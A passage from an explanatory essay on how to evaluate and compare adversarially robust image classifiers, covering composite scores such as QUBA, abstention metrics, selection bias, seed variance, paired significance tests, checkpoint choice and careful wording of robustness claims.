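A plain average of these measures would make little sense, since a good network might have a calibration error of 0.004 and 87 million parameters. Hesse and colleagues also reject averaging each model's ranks, which has the same faults as the mean win rate. Their QUBA score (short for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) instead counts how many standard deviations a model lies from the average on each measure:

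zᵢ = (sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

QUBA = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's result on measure i, and wᵢ is the weight the user gives that measure. The mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ come from the 326 models, leaving out the top and bottom 10%. Calibration error and the number of parameters count negatively. By default, the three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and the other four measures 1 each. The weights add up to 6, so robustness to attacks has one eighteenth of the total weight.

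If μ and σ stay fixed, adding a new model does not change the other models' scores. Hesse and colleagues checked how much these values depend on which models are included by recalculating them from five random samples of 100 models. The resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.97. This suggests that 100 models are enough, but every sample came from the same collection, in which few models had any defence against attacks. A collection of defended classifiers could give quite different values.

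With the default weights, EVA02-B/14 ranks first, with a score of 1.08 and 88% accuracy. None of the top five models used adversarial training. The top five stay fairly similar after doubling the weight of accuracy, robustness or calibration, but doubling the weight of class balance favours the Hiera family of networks.

### How a stronger attack took over the total

Hesse and colleagues also tried AutoAttack in place of their two simpler attacks. Most models in the pool had no defence, and AutoAttack reduced the robustness of nearly all of these to almost zero. The pool's mean robustness fell from 0.20 to 0.04, and the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.03. A robustness of 0.65 is about 4.1 standard deviations above the first mean, (0.65 − 0.20)/0.11, but about 20.3 above the second, (0.65 − 0.04)/0.03.

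With a weight of one eighteenth, those 20.3 standard deviations add 1.13 to the total. A model that was average on the other eight measures would therefore beat EVA02's original score of 1.08. Adversarially trained models took the top five places in the new ranking. The top two models scored 1.45, with about 1.3 of that coming from robustness to attacks, but their accuracies were only 76% and 77%.

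Leaving out the extremes keeps outliers from distorting μ and σ, but it makes the effect larger by raising the outliers' own scores. Suppose 15 of the 326 models had a robustness of 0.65 and the rest were spread around 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation of the full pool would be about 0.13, and the robust models would score about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Removing the top 10% from the calculation would exclude all 15, so the standard deviation would fall to about 0.03 and the robust models' scores would rise to about 20.

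Hesse and colleagues point out that a user could correct this by changing the weights. The weight on robustness would have to fall from 1/3 to about 0.09 for each point of robustness to count as much as before. In general, an extra unit of measure i adds wᵢ/σᵢ to the weighted sum. The user sets wᵢ, but σᵢ depends on the pool, so equal weights don't mean that the user values equal improvements equally.

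A buyer who knows what one unit of each measure is worth can keep the ranking from depending on the pool of models. If one unit of measure i is worth vᵢ, setting its weight to wᵢ = vᵢσᵢ cancels the standard deviation σᵢ. Subtracting the mean then shifts every model's total by the same amount, so the pool doesn't affect the ranking. Standardisation mainly helps buyers who have no such values, but their ranking then depends on how much the models in someone else's collection vary.

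Hesse and colleagues take the result as a sign that AutoAttack is not the best test for their benchmark. That is reasonable for choosing a general-purpose network, but their simpler attacks are a poor guide for choosing a defence. Networks trained with A1, a long training recipe that uses no attacks, averaged 0.47 under the simpler attacks, close to the 0.52 of the adversarially trained networks. Under AutoAttack, the A1 networks averaged 0.05 and the adversarially trained ones 0.68. The rise from 0.52 to 0.68 suggests that AutoAttack ran at a smaller budget, since a stronger attack at the same budget could not leave more pictures correctly classified. Even so, AutoAttack separates the defended networks from the undefended ones far more clearly than the simpler attacks do.

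### Knowing when to abstain

Some systems let a classifier abstain and pass uncertain pictures to a person. Neither the damage estimate nor QUBA directly measures how well a classifier does this under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares how well classifiers do this after training with six existing kinds of adversarial training and with its own method, EV-AT. EV-AT trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class and to keep those amounts steady under attack.

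They used two measures of abstention. AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. AUGRC is the share of all pictures that the classifier answers wrongly, averaged over every possible level of abstention, so lower is better. With an error rate e and an AUROC of A (both as fractions), the two are related by

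AUGRC = e²/2 + (1 − A)·e·(1 − e).

This follows from picking two pictures at random and using the second one's uncertainty as the limit for answering the first. AUGRC is the chance that the classifier gets the first picture wrong but is certain enough to answer it. It gets both wrong with probability e², and the first has the lower uncertainty in half of those cases, which gives e²/2. If it gets only the first wrong, the chance that the first has the lower uncertainty is 1 − A.

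The table gives percentages for five of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with basic data augmentation. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training, and IKL-AT trains the network to give similar outputs for a picture before and after an attack.

| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUROC under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | Mean of clean and AutoAttack AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
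| Standard adversarial training | 51.63 | 97.49 | 12.32 | 7.56 |
| The same with AWP | 53.57 | 96.56 | 11.64 | 7.30 |
| TRADES with AWP | 55.85 | 93.88 | 11.26 | 7.42 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 93.21 | 11.27 | 7.38 |
| EV-AT | 55.38 | 96.98 | 10.70 | 6.45 |

A different existing method is best in each column. IKL-AT is the most accurate under attack, but standard adversarial training better separates its errors from its correct predictions. IKL-AT still has the lower AUGRC of the two because its higher accuracy outweighs its weaker separation. In Sournac and colleagues' results, IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP have the lowest (best) AUGRC under attack of the six existing methods, although the paper describes them as comparatively weak on this measure. The conflict it describes does appear in AUROC, and in the last column, where standard training with AWP does better than both.

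EV-AT has the best AUGRC in both columns and is only 0.8 points less accurate under attack than IKL-AT. It is the researchers' own method, so an independent test would be useful. AutoAttack is also an easy test of abstention. It is designed to change the answer, not to make the wrong answer confident, so it probably leaves many pictures just past the point where the answer changes. That would explain why standard adversarial training has a higher AUROC under AutoAttack (97.49%) than on clean pictures (86.78%).

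PGD with 100 steps is a harder test of abstention. For networks trained with Cutout, which hides part of each training picture, the AUGRC of standard adversarial training rises from 12.20 under AutoAttack to 15.54 under PGD, and the method drops from third to fifth among the six existing methods. EV-AT's lead over the best of those six shrinks from 0.75 to 0.27 when every method uses the same uncertainty score under PGD. An attacker who knows that the system can abstain would aim for confident mistakes, so the PGD results are more relevant to that buyer.

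Abstaining can also leave a lot of work for people. Sournac and colleagues tested networks trained with another kind of augmentation, AugMix, and measured how many attacked pictures each could classify with the risk of error limited to 5%. TRADES with AWP could classify 26% and IKL-AT 23%. A company with few reviewers might have little use for either, however well they rank their mistakes.

### One score or the full table

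A score makes the buyer's weights explicit, so colleagues can dispute them and nobody can quietly change them after seeing which classifier wins. Someone who picks a favourite from a large table also uses weights, but may not be able to say what they are.

But a total can hide a serious weakness. In QUBA, a small parameter count can make up for poor robustness, which a buyer who expects attacks may not accept. A reader who sees only the total also cannot tell that one measure contributed 1.3 of a model's 1.45 points, and cannot add a measure such as abstention later. There is a stronger case for reporting the damage estimate alone, because it is a probability that a buyer can compare with the cost of an attack, but only if someone has measured detection. For defended classifiers, it is therefore more important to publish the full table than a score, though a score can help with the final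 choice.

A buyer can also use the table to find how far a weight can move before the choice changes. One of the two leading models, which is adversarially trained, has a robustness of 0.72 under AutoAttack, about 22.7 standard deviations above the mean. Its other eight measures contribute about 1.1 to the weighted sum, compared with about 6.4 for EVA02. If EVA02's robustness under AutoAttack is about average, the two models tie when the weight on robustness is (6.4 − 1.1)/22.7, or about 0.23. A buyer using the default weight of 0.33 would therefore choose the adversarially trained model, but lowering the weight to 0.2 would change the choice to EVA02.

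## How picking a winner exaggerates its lead

Every measured accuracy depends partly on luck. A rule that picks the configuration with the highest measured accuracy tends to pick one that was lucky in the test, so the winner usually looks better than it is. Statisticians call this selection bias.

### Ten equally good configurations

Suppose a buyer tests ten configurations on 1,000 pictures each, and the true robust accuracy of all ten is 50%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one measured accuracy, is

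√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 points.

If the ten errors are independent, the highest of them averages 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.4 points. The winner would therefore score about 52.4% on average, roughly 0.8 points ahead of second place and almost 5 points ahead of last place, even though all ten are equally robust. The winner's score would be about 4.0 points too high with a hundred candidates, and 0.8 points too high with ten candidates and 10,000 pictures.

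Evaluators normally test every configuration on the same pictures, which reduces the exaggeration. An unusually easy set of pictures raises all ten scores together and doesn't change their order. The order changes only because of pictures that some configurations get right and others get wrong. If each pair of configurations disagrees like this on a share D of the pictures, the expected excess is about 2.4 × √(2D) points. Independent errors correspond to D = 0.5, which gives an excess of about 2.4 points. If D is 0.125, the excess falls to about 1.2 points.

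A configuration far ahead of its rivals wins whether or not it is lucky, so picking it hardly biases its score. The bias is largest when the scores are close, which is also when a buyer most needs accurate figures.

The worst-attack rule creates the opposite error. If a configuration's true accuracy is 50% under each of four norms and the errors are independent, its lowest measured accuracy will be 1.6 points too low on average. The highest of several such minimums can be too high or too low.

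### Different pictures and different seeds

The standard error describes how much a saved network's score would change on another 1,000 pictures from the same source. It doesn't include the variation from retraining, where a new seed gives a different network even with the same defence, settings and training data. A buyer who will install one particular saved network can ignore this variation, but it matters to a buyer who will retrain the defence on their own pictures, and to anyone who claims that one training method is better than another.

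Variation between seeds can be larger than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error researchers usually quote.

But a seed with a high score hasn't necessarily produced a better network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose test accuracies differed by more than one percentage point. It then trained many networks with identical settings and scored each on two halves of the test data. In one set of runs, the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. A developer who trains many copies and keeps the best one may therefore report a higher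 score with almost no real improvement in the network. Neither paper's result is about accuracy under attack, so the developer of a defence would have to measure its seed variation directly.

Suppose the true robust accuracy of each of two defences varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s. If the developers train k networks with each defence, the seeds add a standard error of s√(2/k) to the difference between the two averages. When s is 1 percentage point, this error is 1.4 points with one network per defence and 0.6 points with five. Testing on more pictures does not reduce it.

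### Comparing two classifiers picture by picture

If two classifiers have faced the same attack on the same pictures, an evaluator can compare them more precisely than their percentages allow. Pictures that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell them apart. Let b be the number of pictures that only the first classifier gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two are equally robust, each of these b + c pictures is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The lead is significant at the usual 5% level if

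|b − c| / √(b + c) ≥ 1.96.

Equally robust classifiers would pass this test, known as McNemar's test, only about 5% of the time.

At 8/255 in ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 67.9% for C4 and 66.7% for C6 on 1,000 pictures. C4 leads by 12 pictures. That lead is significant at the 5% level only if b + c, the number of pictures that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right, is at most (12/1.96)², or about 37. An exact test lowers the limit to 30.

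The published results do not include the number of pictures on which the two networks disagree. If their errors were unrelated, the number would be about 440. It is probably much smaller, because some pictures are hard for every network. But fewer than 38 seems unlikely, because two groups trained these networks by different methods. With 100 disagreements, one of two equally robust networks would lead by 12 or more pictures about 27% of the time. At that rate of disagreement, the test would need about 2,700 pictures for the same 1.2-point lead to be significant.

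C4 and C6 also come from a ranking of twenty classifiers, which form 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally robust, we would still expect nine or ten pairs to pass a 5% test. A simple correction divides the 5% by 190, which gives a threshold of 0.026%. C4's lead could not meet this threshold under any pattern of disagreement. Even if the two networks disagreed on only 12 pictures and C4 were right on all of them, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would be 2/2¹², or 0.049%.

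A paired test accounts only for chance in the choice of pictures. It doesn't account for variation between random seeds, or for an attack that happened to work better on one network than on the other.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and the developer must pick one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how much this choice can matter. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new pictures often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls while robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. The table shows robust accuracies in percent, converted from their error rates. The last column is the average over the final five epochs.

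| Test | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞ | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The finding changed the ranking of defences. TRADES had a reported score of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took as a large improvement on ordinary adversarial training, but that score came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its score fell to 49.4%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% when they also used an early checkpoint for it, with the same architecture and attack. Much of TRADES's apparent lead had come from comparing its best checkpoint with the last checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training.

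They had picked the best checkpoints by their scores on the test images, which could itself exaggerate those scores. To check, they held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on them. Selection bias added only 0.2 points here, probably because neighbouring checkpoints make similar mistakes and the test set is large, so nearly all of the eight-point drop on CIFAR-10 is a real loss of robustness.

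Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that robust overfitting was much milder at a training budget of 2/255 than at larger ones, and lists remedies such as data augmentation and methods that favour a flatter loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a training method whose best and last checkpoints perform about equally well. It matches competing methods at their best checkpoints and clearly beats them at their last, so its rank depends on which checkpoints the evaluator compares.

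*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual optimiser, SGD, with a newer one, Muon. An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. The comparison contains reversals in both directions. The results here are union accuracies over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, after training against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes.

| Network | SGD, best | Muon, best | SGD, last | Muon, last |
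|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.37 | 39.27 | 35.07 | 37.83 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.74 | 37.89 | 31.36 | 37.09 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.51 | 39.15 | 33.26 | 11.10 |

On the smallest network, SGD wins with the best checkpoints and Muon wins with the last. On the largest network, Muon wins with the best checkpoints and SGD wins with the last, because Muon's ℓ1 accuracy collapsed late in training.

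On the smallest network, SGD leads by 1.1 points, or 110 of the 10,000 test pictures. This lead is statistically significant if the two networks differ on fewer than about 3,150 pictures, which seems likely. In that case, chance in the selection of test pictures is a poor explanation for the lead, but training with another pair of random seeds could still reverse it.

The "best" checkpoints in this table are those that Yan and colleagues found most robust to ℓ∞ attacks on a small validation subset. They acknowledge that this procedure may introduce selection bias. It can also understate the performance of a network trained for another purpose. For the WideResNet-34-10 they trained with SGD against ℓ1 changes alone, the "best" checkpoint has 33.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 47.6% clean accuracy, while the last has 51.0% under ℓ1 attacks and 83.9% clean accuracy. Muon's lead under ℓ1 attacks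 is therefore 20.3 points with the "best" checkpoints but 7.1 points with the last ones. MultiRobustBench had a similar conflict, in which longer training raised average scores but lowered worst-case ones.

### The selection rule as part of the defence

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a training method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. They studied domain generalisation, in which a developer trains a classifier on pictures from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests it on pictures from a new source. The developer has no validation pictures from that source, just as the developer of a defence has no examples of an unforeseen attack.

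They compared nine training methods on seven datasets under three ways of choosing settings. The first used validation pictures from the training sources. The second left out each training source in turn and chose the settings that did best on the one left out. They called the third an oracle because it used validation pictures from the test source, which a developer would not normally have. The table gives average accuracies for three methods. ERM is ordinary training, while IRM and MMD are meant to make the network rely on features that all sources share.

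| Method | Training sources | Leave one source out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

IRM does worse than ordinary training under the first two rules and better with the oracle. On one dataset of coloured digits, changing only the rule raised IRM's accuracy from 36.3% to 70.2%. Comparing one method's oracle result with another's ordinary result would therefore be badly misleading. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label oracle results and limit how often they consult the test source. They allowed themselves 20 checks per method, using only final checkpoints.

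They also repeated the whole study three times, with new settings, seeds and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in all. If they had only retrained the winning settings, they could not have accounted for one method getting lucky in its search for settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules.

A defence's developer could follow the same advice by publishing the rule for choosing the checkpoint and settings along with the training method. Rivals running the defence can then apply that rule instead of guessing.

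### Validation with and without attacks

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on unaltered pictures takes little compute, but this clean accuracy often rises while robust accuracy falls. In Yan and colleagues' results for PreActResNet-18 with SGD, clean accuracy is 2.0 points higher at the last checkpoint than at the best one, but union accuracy is 5.3 points lower. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) looked at the test pictures that a network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The last checkpoint still classified over 95% of them correctly without the attack, so a clean test would not detect the lost robustness.

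In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Zhang, Peng and Yang tested the two kinds of validation on a problem simple enough that the true error rates can be calculated. Each input is a number x between 0 and 1, and the probability of label 1 rises from 25% at x = 0 to 75% at x = 1. The best classifier changes its answer once, at x = 0.5. Their classifier divides the range into cells and fits a curve in each, and they used the validation data to choose the cell width. If the cells are narrow, the classifier fits chance patterns in the training data and can add needless boundaries between the labels.

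They proved that extra boundaries matter more under attack. Write E₀ for a classifier's clean error above the lowest possible, and Eᵣ for its error above that same level when an attacker can move x by up to r. Let Bᵣ be the chance that a random input lies within reach of a point that gets a different label. Then

½(E₀ + Bᵣ) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + Bᵣ.

Validation on clean data measures only E₀, the error rate without an attack. If a classifier mislabels a narrow strip of the input space, E₀ rises only slightly, but an attack can push any nearby input into the strip and cause an error.

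With 400 examples and 100 repetitions, the classifiers chosen on attacked validation data had lower error under attack than those chosen on clean data, and the advantage grew with r. Their clean error rose only modestly at large r, while Bᵣ rose sharply for the classifiers chosen on clean data. The experiment gives little evidence about the likely size of the gain for image networks, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the simple setting.

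The same paper bounds the cost of choosing among N candidates with n validation examples. On average, the chosen classifier's Eᵣ is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus

C · (log(2N)/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

Here C is a constant, and α is larger when fewer inputs have nearly even odds between the labels. Because this term depends on the logarithm of N, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies it by at most 2.5. A developer can therefore try many settings without increasing the term much, provided that the validation examples are separate from the training data and the attack radius stays fixed, as the theorem requires.

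Choosing settings on clean validation data can lead to the same conclusions about methods as choosing them on disturbed data. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) chose settings for forecasting models twice, first by their results on clean data and then by their worst result on disturbed data. Many of the chosen settings changed, but across three methods and four datasets, 10 of the 12 conclusions about whether a method improved robustness stayed the same. In the other two cases, the measured effect had been close to zero.

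The attack used for validation also has to be stronger than the one used for training. Some developers save time by training against a one-step attack, but this can fail suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network continued to resist the one-step attack. A developer who used the one-step attack to choose a checkpoint could easily have kept one that fails on nearly every image under the ten-step attack.

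### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

A developer who has the full table can also choose the rule. In the constructed table, A, B and C each win under at least one of the five rules, so the developer of any of them could publish a reasonable rule that favours their own configuration. The developer of C4 or C6 could do the same, because C4 leads at the usual budget and C6 leads on the index.

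The more selection rules a developer tries, the more likely it is that at least one will favour their configuration by chance. Suppose three developers each have a configuration, all three are equally good, and each of five rules picks a winner at random and independently. The probability that at least one rule picks a given developer's configuration is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Real rules often agree, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above the one in three for a single rule. Dropping an attack, changing the budget or adjusting the floor has the same effect as trying another rule. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many rules the developer tried.

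The most direct remedy is to write down the selection rule before testing. The rule should specify the attacks, budgets, weights and any minimum scores, as well as how to choose between configurations that are too close to separate. Someone who later finds a good reason to change the rule can report the result under both versions.

Testing the winner on separate data removes the bias from picking the highest score. With the ten equal configurations, a buyer could choose the winner on 500 pictures and report its accuracy on the other 500. The expected result is then 50%, its true accuracy, although the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points. The bias returns if the buyer dislikes the second result and chooses again.

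If a configuration has been tuned to particular attacks, an evaluator needs to test it with attacks that played no part in selection, because new images alone won't expose the tuning. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) chose its checkpoints with PGD and tested the final networks with APGD and AutoAttack. This is a useful precaution, but APGD is a refinement of PGD and makes up half of AutoAttack, so a different kind of attack would better test whether the choice generalises. Holding attacks out of selection can also make the choice worse. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, leaving out one source at a time generally led to worse choices than validating on all the training sources. An evaluator with only three or four attacks may do better to use all of them for selection and find a new one for the final test.

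Training each classifier with several random seeds accounts for luck in training, as long as the developer reports the average and the spread. Reporting only the best of five seeds reintroduces selection bias.

### Wording that matches the evidence

When robustness results are mixed, researchers often call one classifier "more robust" or "the best" without stating the rule they used to compare them. The table gives three wordings that are more precise.

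| Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "X dominates Y" | X is at least as good as Y on every named measure and better on at least one, by more than chance would explain |
| "X is best under this rule and attack set" | a rule fixed before the test, and a lead that holds on pictures not used for the choice |
| "X and Y are not distinguishable" | a paired comparison that chance could explain |

One configuration can dominate another, beating it on every measure, by luck. If two equally good configurations are tested on four measures with independent errors, one of them will lead on all four about one time in eight. This happens more often when the measures use the same pictures, because a configuration that gets lucky on one measure is likely to get lucky on others too. A claim of dominance also has to name its measures, since the leading configuration may fall behind on a norm that wasn't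 tested.

Two classifiers can differ in robustness even when a test fails to distinguish them. If C4 and C6 disagree on 100 pictures, the 95% interval for C4's lead runs from about −0.8 to 3.2 points. The interval includes zero, so the test does not separate them, but it also extends past three points, so the test does not show that they are within three points of each other.

For the constructed configurations, a developer might write: "A is the most robust classifier, winning on two of the three attacks." Suppose each figure in that table comes from the same 1,000 pictures. A's lead of 8 points over B in ℓ∞ would be significant however many pictures they disagreed on. So would B's lead of 25 points in ℓ1. C's lead of 3 points over B on the worst attack is less secure. It compares C under ℓ∞ with B under ℓ1, and is significant only if those two sets of results differ on no more than about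 234 pictures. A version that the evidence supports would be:

No configuration dominates another. At the tested budgets, A has the highest accuracy on clean images and under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, but its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack is only 10%, compared with 35% for B and 40% for C. A is the best choice for a buyer who requires 90% clean accuracy. B has the highest mean accuracy over the three attacks and the smallest maximum regret. C has the highest accuracy under its worst attack, but its 3-point lead over B on that measure may be due to chance.
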